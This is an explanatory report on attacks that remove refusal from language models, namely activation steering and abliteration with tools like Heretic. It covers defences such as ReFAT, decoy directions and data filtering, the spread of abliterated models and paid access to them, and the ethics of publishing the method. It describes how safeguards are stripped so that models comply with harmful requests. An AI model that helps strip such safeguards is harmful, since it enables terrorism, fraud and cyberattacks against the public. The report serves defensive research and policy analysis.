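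### Who can steer

Anyone who runs an open-weight model can add or subtract any vector at any strength. Users of a closed model normally can't, but they can still exploit a developer's mistake. In experiments by Xiong and colleagues, the attackers had no access to the steering and only sent requests to models that a developer had already weakened.

Some providers have offered steering as a service. Korznikov and colleagues used a public interface from the interpretability company Goodfire that let users steer Llama 3.1 8B by choosing labelled concepts. They selected "brand identity", which had done well in their earlier tests, and the model complied with harmful requests at the default settings. Blocking concepts with dangerous names would not have prevented this. Providers would do better to check the model's answers, whichever concept the user picks.

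Preventative steering requires more access than harmful steering because whoever applies it must control the model's training as well as its activations. Developers and people who fine-tune open-weight models can do this. Customers who only upload data to a company's fine-tuning service must rely on the company to add the vector and remove it afterward.

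## Attempts to make removal methods harder to reverse

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues showed how to delete refusal from a model's weights, and other researchers then built defences against this attack. These defences mostly work against the attack as first published but do much worse against an attacker who adapts. Leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data has held up better, but it only helps against misuse that depends on knowledge the model would otherwise have learned.

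### Spreading refusal over a longer answer

Chat models usually refuse with a short stock phrase. In *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025) suspected that this uniformity concentrates refusal in one direction and makes it easy to delete. They trained three small chat models to give a neutral overview of the topic, then refuse, then explain the ethical reasons for refusing. The training data combined 4,289 of these refusals, written by OpenAI's GPT-4o, with 5,711 ordinary answers to keep the models helpful.

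They then computed a new refusal direction for each retrained model and deleted it. The table shows the share of 550 harmful questions that each model refused before and after the deletion:

| Model | Ordinary refusals, before | Ordinary refusals, after | Extended refusals, before | Extended refusals, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 7B | 100.0% | 20.7% | 100.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 93.1% | 15.1% | 100.0% | 90.9% |
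| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 93.8% | 13.6% | 100.0% | 96.7% |

The retraining lowered MMLU scores by only 0.6 to 1.3 points. Deleting the direction afterwards lowered them by a further 4.6 points for Llama and 5.2 for the smallest Qwen model, leaving the attacker with a weaker model that still refused. The refusal results are open to some doubt because a second model scored the answers as safe or unsafe, and an answer that gave only the neutral overview would presumably have counted as a refusal.

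Abu Shairah and colleagues' explanation, that refusal had spread out, is less convincing than their result. As evidence, they measured the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless requests, and found that deleting the direction reduced it less in the retrained models. But after the deletion, the ordinary Llama model still had a larger distance than the retrained one (83.3 against 61.0) and refused far less often, so distance alone can't explain why a model keeps refusing.

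If refusal has spread over several directions, the obvious next attack is to delete several of them, but the paper tests only the deletion of a single direction.

### Training with the refusal direction missing

A model may also learn to refuse without the direction. In refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), Yu, Hambardzumyan and colleagues (2024), in *Robust LLM safeguarding via refusal feature adversarial training*, repeatedly remove the direction during fine-tuning and still train the model to refuse. For a harmful request with activations a and a refusal y as the target answer, they minimise

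p × loss(y | a − d) + (1 − p) × loss(y | a)

Here d is the average activation for harmful requests minus the average for harmless ones, and p is how often training subtracts it. The loss is low when the model gives the refusal a high probability. Subtracting d makes the average activation for harmful requests equal to the average for harmless ones, so the model has to rely on some other sign that a request is harmful. Harmless requests keep their activations and their helpful answers. The researchers keep recomputing d because it shifts as the weights change.

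They compared this with training on the same refusals without removing the direction. These are the attack success rates when the researchers ablated the direction in the finished models:

| Model | Undefended | Ordinary refusal training | ReFAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% |
| Mistral 7B | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% |
| Gemma 7B | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% |

Removing the direction during training produced nearly all the improvement in Llama, while ordinary refusal training produced most of it in Gemma. ReFAT changed MMLU scores by less than a point.

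ReFAT also helped against attacks that only reword the request. Yu and colleagues found that four such attacks all pushed activations away from refusal along the same direction, and that restoring the activations' original component along that direction made the attacks largely ineffective. ReFAT cut the success rate of one automated rewording attack on Llama from 29.9% to 11.5%. The defence could still fail when a prompt led the model to use another language or slang. Yu and colleagues suggest computing the direction from more varied text, since theirs came from standard English instructions.

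### Planting a decoy

The attack finds the refusal direction by subtracting the model's average activation on harmless requests from its average on harmful ones, so a defender can try to distort this difference. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2026), in *Decoy Direction Optimization*, rewrite a few neurons that contribute little to the model's output. When an activation has a large component along the refusal direction, these neurons add a large signal along a decoy direction at right angles to it. The signal grows roughly with the square of the component and stays close to zero when the component is negative, so it appears mainly on harmful requests. An attacker who subtracts the averages then gets mostly the decoy direction.

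Suppose a toy model represents formality along its first axis, with formal letters averaging (2, 0) and casual notes (0, 0). A decoy adds 10 to the formal letters along the second axis. The difference between the averages is now (2, 10), which gives a unit direction of about (0.20, 0.98). If a later layer contributes pure formality, (1, 0), ablating the new direction leaves (0.96, −0.19), so the layer still adds nearly all of its formality.

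Randomly chosen decoys lowered the success rate of ablation in Llama 3 8B only from 85.1% to 72.3%. Muhamed and colleagues therefore simulate the attack while they adjust the decoys and favour those that leave the model's answers unchanged after ablation. One run takes about two minutes on a single graphics card.

They compared the result with ReFAT and with RepBend, a defence that retrains a model to reshape its internal representations. Heretic is an automated tool that tries many versions of the weight edit, and its column gives the most successful of 200 attempts. In the repeated attack, the attacker recomputes the direction after each ablation and ablates again, for up to eight rounds. The last column shows how often each model answered harmless questions that merely sound dangerous:

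| Version of Llama 3 8B | Standard ablation | Heretic | Repeated ablation, worst round | MMLU | Harmless questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 85.1% | 88.7% | – | 68.1% | 94.8% |
| ReFAT | 4.4% | 85.3% | 60% | 67.2% | 60.4% |
| RepBend | 4.8% | 1.3% | 58% | 64.4% | 98.4% |
| Decoys | 1.8% | 18.0% | 65% | 66.8% | 91.6% |

The decoys did best against standard ablation and reduced Heretic's success by about 70 percentage points. They lowered the MMLU score by 1.3 points and the score on a ten-point test of conversation quality from 7.89 to 7.38. ReFAT was nearly useless against Heretic. RepBend stopped Heretic almost completely, but in a separate test on Mistral 7B, standard ablation had a success rate of 81.0% against it, compared with 86.3% against the undefended model. Repeated ablation eventually succeeded more than half the time against every defence in the table.

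The decoy row also combines two versions of the method, with the 65% coming from a version with eight groups of decoys and the other figures from a simpler one. One version can't easily do everything, because if a defender divides a fixed total strength B equally among k decoys, each has a strength of B/√k. Covering 16 directions therefore leaves each decoy a quarter as strong as a single one. In a test of the simpler version, ablating one direction succeeded on 4% of requests and ablating 16 succeeded on 39%.

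Muhamed and colleagues can restore the model's lost performance on harmless questions by deleting a direction for excessive refusal. Abliteration uses the same operation on a different target. The deletion raised the share of harmless questions answered to 99.2%, but Heretic's success rate also rose, to 22.3%.

### Making harmful and harmless requests look alike

Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, borrow an idea from concept erasure. Fully erasing the difference between harmful and harmless requests would take refusal with it, so the researchers, at the bank J.P. Morgan, instead train a model so that the two groups overlap along the refusal direction while it continues to refuse one and answer the other. Their measure of separation is

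(difference between the groups' average components)² / (sum of the groups' variances)

If formal and casual letters have average components of 5 and 1 along some direction, and each group has a variance of 1, the separation is (5 − 1)² / (1 + 1) = 8. Moving the averages to 3.2 and 2.8 lowers the separation to 0.08. An attacker can still compute a direction from the averages, but ablating that direction removes little that the model relies on.

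On Qwen2.5 7B, ablation produced an average harm score of 0.052 out of 1 on the defended model, compared with 0.801 on the undefended one. Under Heretic, the scores were 0.171 and 0.847, and MMLU hardly changed. One rival defence had lower harm scores on this model, but only 54% of the answers were coherent. The new method ranked first of seven defences on all eight models on a combined score for safety and usefulness, but Brugere and colleagues were testing their own method, and the attacker's example requests largely overlapped with the ones used in training. They did not test an attacker who searches for a new direction on the defended model or trains it further. The decoy method appeared too late for them to include.

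ReFAT did badly here too. Its harm score under ablation on Qwen2.5 7B was 0.734, only slightly below the undefended model's. On five of the eight models, its combined score was worse than with no defence. Brugere and colleagues used ReFAT's published default settings, mostly on models that Yu and colleagues had not designed it for, so careful tuning might improve these results.

The comparison also shows that a defence can look successful by making the model unusable. A version of Llama 3.2 1B trained with another method, latent adversarial training, had a harm score of 0.003 but refused 86% of harmless requests. Ranking by harm score alone would have placed it above models that people could use.

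### Leaving the knowledge out

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (May 2026), Kuo, Smith and Yadav found that current open-weight safeguards remain vulnerable to simple attacks. They conclude that robust safety will require removing harmful knowledge instead of relying on refusal.

Refusal leaves a model's knowledge in place. A model that refuses to discuss chess openings may still know them all, so anything that stops the refusal makes them available. If the model never learned the openings, ablation and steering can't recover them. The attacker has to supply the information or train the model further on suitable texts.

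O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tested this by training models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered data. They tried to keep out biology that serves as a harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. A keyword list flagged documents for removal, and in a milder version a classifier rechecked some of them. The strictest filter removed 8.4% of the documents in the main stage of training. Filtering used less than 1% of the computing needed to train a model, and they found no loss of unrelated abilities.

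Multiple-choice scores can overstate what a filtered model knows. On the biology part of WMDP, always picking the longest answer scores 46%, compared with the 25% expected from guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also ran a version that scores each answer without showing the model the alternatives, and the filtered models performed at chance on it.

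The main attack was to train the filtered models on the missing subject. The models withstood up to 10,000 training steps on about 300 million tokens (pieces of text), more than ten times as much as the best defences added after training. Further training on unrelated Wikipedia text didn't restore the knowledge either. The same training quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that scrambles a finished model's activations on harmful material.

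The researchers also trained models on deliberately false biology texts, to teach them wrong information rather than only withhold correct information. This worked no better than filtering alone, and it often raised the filtered models' test scores. The researchers suspect that the false texts made the models familiar enough with the subject to exploit clues in the test questions.

Filtered models could still use information that an attacker put in the prompt, such as a passage containing the answer. Adding circuit breaking prevented this, but no combination of defences worked when the attacker both trained the model further and supplied the passage. O'Brien and colleagues point out that a person who can search for such a passage can also use the search without the model. However, a capable model might still be better than a novice at finding and combining sources.

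Filtering also works only for some kinds of content. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) review the evidence in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* and find that filtering works for whole fields of science, but not for narrower topics or for tendencies such as toxicity. They also cite OpenAI's tests of GPT-OSS, in which one attempt at filtering did not work. The SmolLM2 models that Agnihotri and colleagues abliterated fit this pattern, since the versions trained only on filtered and rewritten text still lost many of their refusals. A developer can leave out most virology papers, but a useful model has to recognise flattery and rudeness, so a steering vector can always strengthen those concepts. Computer security is similarly hard to filter because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge.

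### Copies that no defence can reach

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. The company was able to restore the previous version because GPT-4o ran on OpenAI's servers. Casper and colleagues contrast this with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model downloaded more than 3 million times a month. OpenAI could stop distributing it, but could not change or withdraw the copies people already had.

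Defences developed after a model's release protect only later releases. The Llama 3 results demonstrate the decoy method, but they don't make the existing Llama 3 safer, because attackers can still download the original and abliterate it. Muhamed and colleagues assume that the attacker has only the defended weights and does not train them further. The first assumption is realistic for a new model if its developer adds the decoys before anyone else gets a copy, but the second is less reliable because anyone with the weights can train them.

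Even a defence that is present from the start can't be updated in copies already downloaded, so attackers can keep trying new methods against it on their own computers for years. Casper and colleagues report that in tests by outside researchers, the best defences added after the main training withstand only several hundred steps of hostile training. They add that even an attack requiring thousands of steps may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, and that nobody yet knows whether finding suitable training data would be a serious obstacle.

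## What happened after the refusal method was published

People had uploaded hundreds of abliterated models before researchers had defences against abliteration to test. The number has since grown to thousands, and in September 2026 a start-up began selling access to some of them. Public uptake is better documented for abliteration than for any other reversal, though there is far better evidence of how many of these models exist than of how people use them.

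### From a blog post to a subscription

Arditi and colleagues described the refusal direction in a blog post in April 2024 and in a paper that June. Four days before the paper appeared, Labonne (2024) published *Uncensor any LLM with abliteration*, a tutorial based on the blog post, with code that readers could run. Labonne calls refusals crucial for preventing misuse but says they also limit a model's flexibility.

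A developer known as FailSpy released a software library for the method in the same month, according to *Jailbreaking Any Open-Source Model in One Line*, a history of the technique. FailSpy also used it to add a direction instead of deleting one, which gave a model a melancholy personality.

For more than a year, removing refusals this way took some knowledge of how models work. Then, in late 2025, Philipp Emanuel Weidmann released Heretic, a tool that automates the process with a single command. Muhamed and colleagues later used Heretic to test their decoys.

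In *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, the AI security company 10a Labs (2026) counted original "uncensored" models on Hugging Face, a common label for models whose makers have removed refusals by any method. People published about 89 a month in the 22 months before Heretic was released and about 338 a month in the four and a half months after. The number of accounts producing them grew from roughly 640 to more than 1,055. Heretic's users were more likely to make a second model than people who used fine-tuning.

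Heretic accounted for 54% of the new models in early 2026, which would be roughly 180 a month at the higher rate. The remaining 155 or so a month is still well above the old total of 89, so Heretic may not explain the whole increase. However, 10a Labs could not identify the tool behind 38% of the models, and some of those could also have been made with Heretic.

Other people then make compressed copies that fit on a home computer. 10a Labs found 8,164 of these for 3,471 originals. Three accounts had made 52% of the copies. One of those accounts has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but copies of its models still circulate.

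A start-up called Abliteration AI sells the subscription service, with prices starting at $20 a month (Mills, 2026, *AI Safety Removal Service Sells for $20 a Month*). Customers send their requests to abliterated models over the internet, so they don't need a powerful computer or any skill in editing weights. One of the models is a version of GLM-5.3, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. The start-up's home page, *Unrestricted AI API + Enterprise Policy Gateway*, offers customers audit logs and lets them set their own rules for what the model may do. The start-up also advertises that it keeps no data by default, so it may have little record of any misuse.

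In May 2026, the Financial Times and the AI security company Alice ran a test in which Heretic removed a model's safeguards in under ten minutes. The summary at the top of Mills's article credits that speed to the service, which had not yet opened. According to the law firm Akerman, a journalist removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 on an ordinary laptop. The speed is surprising, since Llama 3.3 has 70 billion parameters and *Jailbreaking Any Open-Source Model in One Line* reports that Heretic takes 30 to 110 minutes, depending on the model's size.

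Abliteration AI already has competitors. 10a Labs describes a company called Venice that commissioned its own uncensored model and also sells access to one made with Heretic. AllModels' *Abliterated Model Router* forwards requests to several providers of abliterated models. Such hosting was rare a year earlier. In October 2025, *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) found only one uncensored model among the 529 available through OpenRouter, a large marketplace for hosted models.

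### How many models there are

Hugging Face listed over 6,000 abliterated models in May 2026, compared with about 600 in 2024, according to NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*. NPR also cites a finding by NCITE, a counterterrorism research consortium supported by the US Department of Homeland Security, that abliterated models now outnumber models whose safeguards were removed in other ways. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that more than 6,500 models were tagged as abliterated, uncensored or heretic in July 2026.

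Sokhansanj counted 8,600 models altered by any method, with 43 million downloads. *Jailbreaking Any Open-Source Model in One Line* gives these figures without a source, just after introducing abliteration, so a reader could easily think they cover only abliterated models. The total may also include models made for interactive fiction without the aim of removing safeguards, because the search terms included "uncensored", "unlock" and "roleplay", and Sokhansanj kept some ambiguous results.

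Two more counts used different methods again. Orr (2026), in *One Pass to Break Them All*, a study for Alice, gives the number of models tagged "abliterated". *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025) looked for uncensored models among more than 700,000 on Hugging Face. The last column of the table gives cumulative downloads where the source reports a total:

| Source | Date | What it counts | Models | Downloads |
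|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Consiglieres in the Shadow* | August 2025 (published) | Uncensored, any method | 11,598 | – |
| Sokhansanj | September 2025 | Matches for a broad list of terms, any method | 8,608 | 43.1 million |
| Orr | March 2026 | Tagged "abliterated" | over 4,800 | over 3.5 million |
| 10a Labs | March 2026 | Uncensored originals, any method, without copies | 3,471 | – |
| NPR | May 2026 | Abliterated | over 6,000 | – |
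| Heretic's creator, via Akerman | May 2026 | Made with Heretic | over 3,500 | 13 million |
| Stokel-Walker | July 2026 | Tagged abliterated, uncensored or heretic | over 6,500 | – |

Every source that tracks growth reports a rise in the number of uncensored models. The table appears to show a fall of nearly half since 2025, mostly because its sources use different definitions. 10a Labs counts an original and its three compressed copies as one model, but a search by tag could count four. Tag counts also depend on what uploaders choose to write. Someone who uses Heretic may tag the result "heretic" but not "abliterated", or add no tag at all. The tenfold rise NPR reported is probably real, but some of it may come from copying and from the label becoming more popular.

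The download figures are even harder to compare. The 13 million downloads for Heretic are nearly four times Orr's total for all models tagged "abliterated" two months earlier. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* reports an average of 15,461 downloads per model, which implies a total of about 179 million, or four times Sokhansanj's total. Hugging Face also counts repeat downloads, so someone who runs a model on a newly rented computer every day can add one each time. Sokhansanj notes that one ordinary 7-billion-parameter Qwen model had 38.4 million downloads, nearly as many as all 8,608 altered models together.

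### What the stripped models will do

The uploaded models answer most harmful requests. Sokhansanj gave 50 unsafe requests to 20 altered models and five unaltered ones. The altered models complied with 80.0% on average and the unaltered ones with 19.2%. Partial answers counted as compliance, and the two groups were not matched versions of the same models, so the gap is only a rough measure of the alterations' effect.

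Orr made the direct comparison by running Heretic on five models with 8 to 30 billion parameters. Their compliance with 110 harmful requests rose from 5.8% to 98.0%. A sixth model, a version of Llama 3.1 from the Dolphin family, still declined 42.7% of the requests even though its makers had already fine-tuned it to remove restrictions. Abliterating it with Heretic reduced that to 2.7%.

Tech Against Terrorism, which works against terrorists' use of technology, included two stripped models in a pilot benchmark published in July 2026. The two models complied with 89% and 100% of requests for help with terrorism. The pilot graded nearly 2,500 answers from 27 models, so each model probably answered only about 90 requests.

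The other 25 models did not refuse reliably. Across the whole pilot, only 57% of answers were full refusals, and changing the stated purpose of a request from causing harm to doing research raised compliance from 17% to 42%. A person with a plausible excuse can therefore often get an unaltered model to comply, so stripping its safeguards makes less difference than a reader might infer from the 100% figure.

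All these rates measure how often models comply, and Orr points out that a model can comply and still be wrong. Tech Against Terrorism also tried to measure usefulness by comparing answers with what a competent person could find through web searches. About a third of the answers gave real help beyond that, but the figure combines all 27 models.

How much a stripped model can help depends on how capable the original was, and by 2026 some open-weight models were very capable. In September, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reported Anthropic's tests comparing GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had released Mythos Preview only to selected defenders because it could build sophisticated cyberattacks by itself.

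*Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) summarises the results of two tests. In the larger one, the models had to build a complete attack from a known flaw in the part of Chrome that runs JavaScript. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview in 56, a difference small enough to be chance. In the second test, on 100 tasks involving other open-source software, GLM-5.3 succeeded at 4% and Mythos Preview at 6%. GLM-5.3's predecessor had scored zero on those tasks.

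Fasano and colleagues bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time with simple techniques, and they describe the model as released without meaningful safeguards. Vonk puts the cost of removing the safeguards at about $1,200, and Stokel-Walker reports that the model then complied with every harmful request in a separate set of tests. But abliteration had little protection left to remove, because even the least successful of the simple techniques worked most of the time.

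Anthropic sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, so it has an interest in showing that open ones are dangerous. However, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had also rated GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyberattacks in its own assessment, published 12 days earlier.

### What people use them for

Most of these models run on users' own computers, where neither the developer nor Hugging Face can see the requests. Evidence about their use therefore comes mainly from what people say in public and the software they publish.

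NPR reported that some users of the social network X said they had made pornography with abliterated models, and that a person in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack. Both claims are unverified. NPR also reported that someone on a cybercrime forum recommended Heretic to a person who wanted AI help with scam calls, which doesn't show that anyone used it for that purpose.

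10a Labs searched GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and found 1,643 programs that use or recommend an uncensored model. It classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning they were designed for purposes such as hacking or fraud. The rest could be used for harmless or harmful purposes. A language model sorted the programs in one pass, and nobody checked its accuracy against human judgements, so the 25% is a rough estimate. Some of the programs may also have no users.

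Researchers and sellers also cite legitimate uses. Noam Schwartz, Alice's chief executive, told NPR that unrestricted models can help catch criminals and research cybersecurity, and Samuel Hunter of NCITE said police could use them to simulate terrorist attacks. Abliteration AI markets its service for testing other AI systems, training content filters and generating artificial data. In *Abliteration AI verdient Geld mit enthemmten KI-Modellen* (2026), the German news site heise online accepts that the service helps security teams but warns of new risks of misuse.

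Weidmann compares AI to a search engine and objects to a few large companies deciding what it may say. The Chinese-language article *Hugging Face遭揭露藏網絡攻擊AI模型 開源安全風險浮現* (何, 2026) reports his claim that most demand comes from legitimate research. It also quotes cybersecurity expert Alan Woodward, who worries about free distribution but agrees that the models help professionals investigate vulnerabilities.

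These uses are plausible, but there is little evidence of how much abliteration helps with them. In Isaac and Gervais's tests, it barely improved small models' performance on defensive-security tasks, because the models mostly failed from lack of skill rather than refusal. A more capable model might benefit more. No one has the data on users' purposes needed to test Weidmann's claim about demand.

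### Evidence of harm

None of these reports traces a completed attack or fraud to an abliterated model. Tech Against Terrorism keeps a list of more than 30 real plots and attacks in which people used AI as an assistant. These cases are linked to over 70 deaths and involve at least 11 AI tools, but the totals don't show whether any of those tools was an abliterated model. NPR notes that people have also used popular chatbots, with their safeguards in place, to plan mass attacks.

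GLM-5.3 is a more specific test because Anthropic had publicly warned about it. More than a month after Zhipu released the weights, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert knew of no serious attack publicly attributed to the model (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Lambert sees this as an argument against banning open models. The lack of known attacks does count against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time, and victims of a cyberattack often can't tell which model the attacker used, if any.

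People who download altered models also risk getting malware, because the files can contain hidden programs. In November 2026, Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned all 3.3 million public model repositories on Hugging Face and found five malicious models. The main group's GGUF files hid a program that could give an attacker remote control of a Windows computer. GGUF is a format for running models on home computers, and more than half of the altered models in Sokhansanj's count use it. The "victims" in the title are 2,428 downloads, and some of the people who downloaded the files may never have run the hidden program. The same method would work with a model that still refuses harmful requests, so abliteration itself does not cause this risk.

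### How much the publication caused

People were removing safeguards well before the April 2024 blog post. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* dates the rise in new uncensored models from April 2023. It found 42 for that month and 872 by March 2025. The usual method was fine-tuning. Orr cites a 2023 study in which as few as ten harmful examples were enough to override safety training, and Sokhansanj cites a team that stripped most of the safeguards from a 70-billion-parameter model for less than $200.

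Developers had also published base models, which have had no safety training. Anyone could train one to follow instructions using examples that contained no refusals. One prolific producer in the 10a Labs data has fine-tuned models in a similar way since January 2024, using conversations with the refusals filtered out.

The publication changed how people remove refusals. Labonne's tutorial credits the blog post directly, and by 2026 abliteration had overtaken all other methods, if NCITE is right. The drop in estimated computing cost, from under $200 to under $5 for a 70-billion-parameter model, helps explain why.

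The publication may also have increased the total, but this is much less certain. Sokhansanj found the strongest growth in the second half of 2024, just after the paper, which is consistent with such an effect. But that growth also followed a series of new open-weight models, and Sokhansanj links earlier jumps to such releases. The sharpest rise in the 10a Labs data came about a year and a half after the paper, when Heretic appeared. Heretic depends on the published method, so the paper contributed to that rise, but the change in late 2025 was that the method became easier to use.

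10a Labs found that the number of programs built on uncensored models began to climb in mid-2025, before Heretic, as it became easier to install models through Ollama, software for running them on a home computer. Of the 1,643 programs, 499 use models from the Dolphin family, which includes the fine-tuned model in Orr's test. The maker whose models were most often repackaged by others, and who publishes many abliterated ones, supplies 109. Much of this software could therefore exist even if nobody had published the refusal direction.

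Someone else might have developed abliteration anyway. According to *Jailbreaking Any Open-Source Model in One Line*, a paper from October 2023 had already shown that adding a "harmlessness" direction to a model could make it answer harmful requests. If another team would have developed abliteration within months, the publication mainly made it available sooner. A monthly count of models by method, starting well before April 2024, would at least show whether abliteration replaced fine-tuning or added to it. The 10a Labs data begin only in January 2024, and their average of 89 models a month combines the periods before and after the refusal method was published.

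## Arguments for and against publishing reversible methods

Arditi and colleagues published the refusal method in 2024, arguing that doing so introduced no new risk. Neel Nanda, who supervised the work, later decided that one step in that argument was wrong, though he still thinks publication made little difference to the risk. Similar arguments come up whenever a removal method also works in reverse, and most depend on facts that differ between methods.

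### What a paper can give away

*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when true information spreads and may cause harm or help someone cause it. Specific details, such as a blueprint, create a data hazard. A general idea can create an idea hazard even without the details, because a well-prepared person can work them out. Sometimes that person only needs to learn that the thing is possible. Drawing attention to a potent idea that is already public creates an attention hazard, because there are countless ways to do harm and narrowing the search helps an adversary.

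The refusal work involved all three hazards. The April 2024 post linked to a notebook of working code. Its main idea, that deleting one direction removes most refusals, can be stated in one sentence. Most of the attention came later and from other people, through tutorials, software and the catchy name "abliteration". Keeping the code private would have reduced only the data hazard, and only slightly, because the post also gives the formula for the weight edit, and a competent programmer could write the code from that.

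Bostrom deliberately doesn't weigh the harms on his list against the benefits of information, so each is a reason to be careful but doesn't settle whether to publish.

### Whether an older method makes a new one harmless

The 2024 argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. People could already undo a chat model's safety training cheaply by fine-tuning it on harmful examples.
2. The developers of all the models in the study had also published the base models, which had no safety training.
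3. Anyone who really wants a model that doesn't refuse will use one of these routes.
4. Therefore a further method adds no new risk.

*Refusal in LLMs is mediated by a single direction* states every part of this argument except the third premise, which comes from Nanda's later review below the post. In it, he recalls thinking that anyone who cared would just fine-tune the model.

The first premise is sound, and *what does abliteration actually cost* gives the example of Wizard-Vicuna-13B-Uncensored, a fine-tuned model that Eric Hartford released in 2023. The second premise was true of the models in the study, but it supports the argument less because a base model needs further training before it will hold a conversation. It also fails for any model whose developer keeps the base version private, whereas abliteration needs only the chat version.

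By June, Arditi and colleagues were more guarded, conceding in their paper that the method "marginally lowers the bar" for removing safeguards from open-weight models. This is closer to the truth than "no new risk", but they still assume that the lower bar would matter to very few people.

Nanda now writes that he was "wrong" about that assumption because "there was real demand". He counts about 5,000 models on Hugging Face with "abliterated" in the name, three with more than 100,000 downloads. He guesses that the method caught on because other people wrote good libraries and tutorials, and because it is easier and cheaper than fine-tuning, which matters a lot to hobbyists with little money or computing power.

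The mistake is easy to state with a little notation. Let N(c) be the number of people willing to bear a cost c, in money, time and skill, to get some result. If the old method costs c₀ and the new one costs c₁, the new method adds

N(c₁) − N(c₀)

people. Suppose 100 people in a town would bake their own bread if it took three hours of work, and 900 would if it took ten minutes. A bread machine then adds 800 bakers, although everyone already had flour and an oven. The third premise amounts to saying that this difference is zero. An older route shows that c₀ is finite, and tells us nothing about how many people are waiting for something cheaper.

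Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, offer a fuller way to assess marginal risk, the risk that a release adds beyond what was already possible. They wrote about open-weight models, but their steps also work for methods. An analyst names the threat, estimates the existing risk and defences, looks for evidence of added risk, asks how easily people could defend against it, and states the remaining uncertainty. For most kinds of misuse, they found too little research to say how much risk open models add. The 2024 argument by Arditi and colleagues is incomplete by this standard, because they established that a risk already existed and inferred that they were adding none, or in June very little, without estimating the demand for an easier method.

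Marginal comparisons can also miss cumulative effects, even with better data, because each new method becomes part of the baseline for judging the next. Fine-tuning was already a cheap way to remove safeguards, the refusal direction made removal cheaper, and Heretic made it easy. Each step looks modest compared with the one before it, so a series of papers can make removal far easier even though every one of them passes the test. The sensible remedy is to add a second comparison with a fixed earlier date, though this won't identify which paper in the series should have been withheld.

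### One uploader, many users

Another of Nanda's premises has held up better. With an open-weight model, only one person has to remove the refusals and upload the result, and everyone else can download it. Such people existed before 2024, so he still believes that jailbroken open models would have been available even if the method had not been published.

The argument that someone would remove a model's safeguards even if the method weren't published is more convincing for famous models than for obscure ones. Suppose each person able to remove a given model's safeguards independently has a 2% chance of doing so this year. With n such people, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98ⁿ. If 500 people are able to do it for a famous model, someone almost certainly will, whether or not the method is published. If only 20 are able to do it for an obscure model, the chance is 33%, but if publishing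 the method raises that number to 200, the chance becomes 98%.

Abliteration probably changed little for the most popular models, because somebody would have fine-tuned them to remove refusals anyway. It would have had more effect on the many other sizes and versions, and on how soon after each release a copy without refusals appeared. Counts of uploads by model and date could test this.

A single uploader's reach is also an argument against publishing, because one tutorial can serve any number of uploaders. Researchers control only whether the finding becomes public. Other people then decide how easy to make the method, as Labonne, FailSpy and Weidmann did, so anyone weighing publication has to predict what they will do. WYSU (2026), a radio station that carried the NPR story on abliteration, quotes Noam Schwartz of the security company Alice as saying that removing safeguards once needed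 a data scientist, a senior employee at a leading lab, and now needs a laptop costing about $400. Schwartz is right that it has become easier, but he exaggerates the expertise it once required, since hobbyists were fine-tuning refusals out of models in 2023. His company also sells protection against such things.

The additional users an easier method attracts are by definition people who wouldn't have gone to the trouble of fine-tuning, so they should be less determined on average than those who would. Organised criminals gain relatively little from an easier method, because a malicious service needs only one competent person behind it. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* cites earlier research showing that criminals increasingly run such services on uncensored models.

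The ease of removing safeguards could plausibly make a difference for a lonely or impulsive person, who would be unlikely to start by assembling training data. Samuel Hunter, of the counterterrorism consortium NCITE, told NPR that some abliterated models cheerfully praise a user's plan to build a bomb, and he worries about the effect on someone with no other social contact. This is a worry rather than a documented case.

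In November 2026, Arditi told the news site Transformer "I honestly feel a bit torn" about the uploaded models. Stokel-Walker quotes him in a passage on whether Hugging Face should allow abliterated models on its site, so his doubt appears to be about distributing the models, not about publishing the paper. The cybersecurity expert Alan Woodward also distinguishes the two in that article. He accepts that criminals could strip the safeguards themselves but thinks that mass distribution goes further. Someone could consistently defend the 2024 paper and want Hugging Face to take the models down.

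### What defenders gain, and how much detail they need

Arditi and colleagues also gave positive reasons for publishing. They hoped that showing how brittle safety training is would inform decisions about releasing more powerful open models and motivate people to build sturdier safeguards.

The argument about marginal risk also weakens the argument that publication warns defenders. If fine-tuning had already given attackers what they needed, defenders had already learned from it that the safeguards were weak. A fair comparison measures benefits and harms against the same baseline, and on that baseline the refusal paper added only a little to the general warning, just as Arditi and colleagues believed it added only a little to the danger.

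It did contribute a mechanism. ReFAT and the decoy defence have limits, but nobody could have designed either one knowing only that fine-tuning removes refusals.

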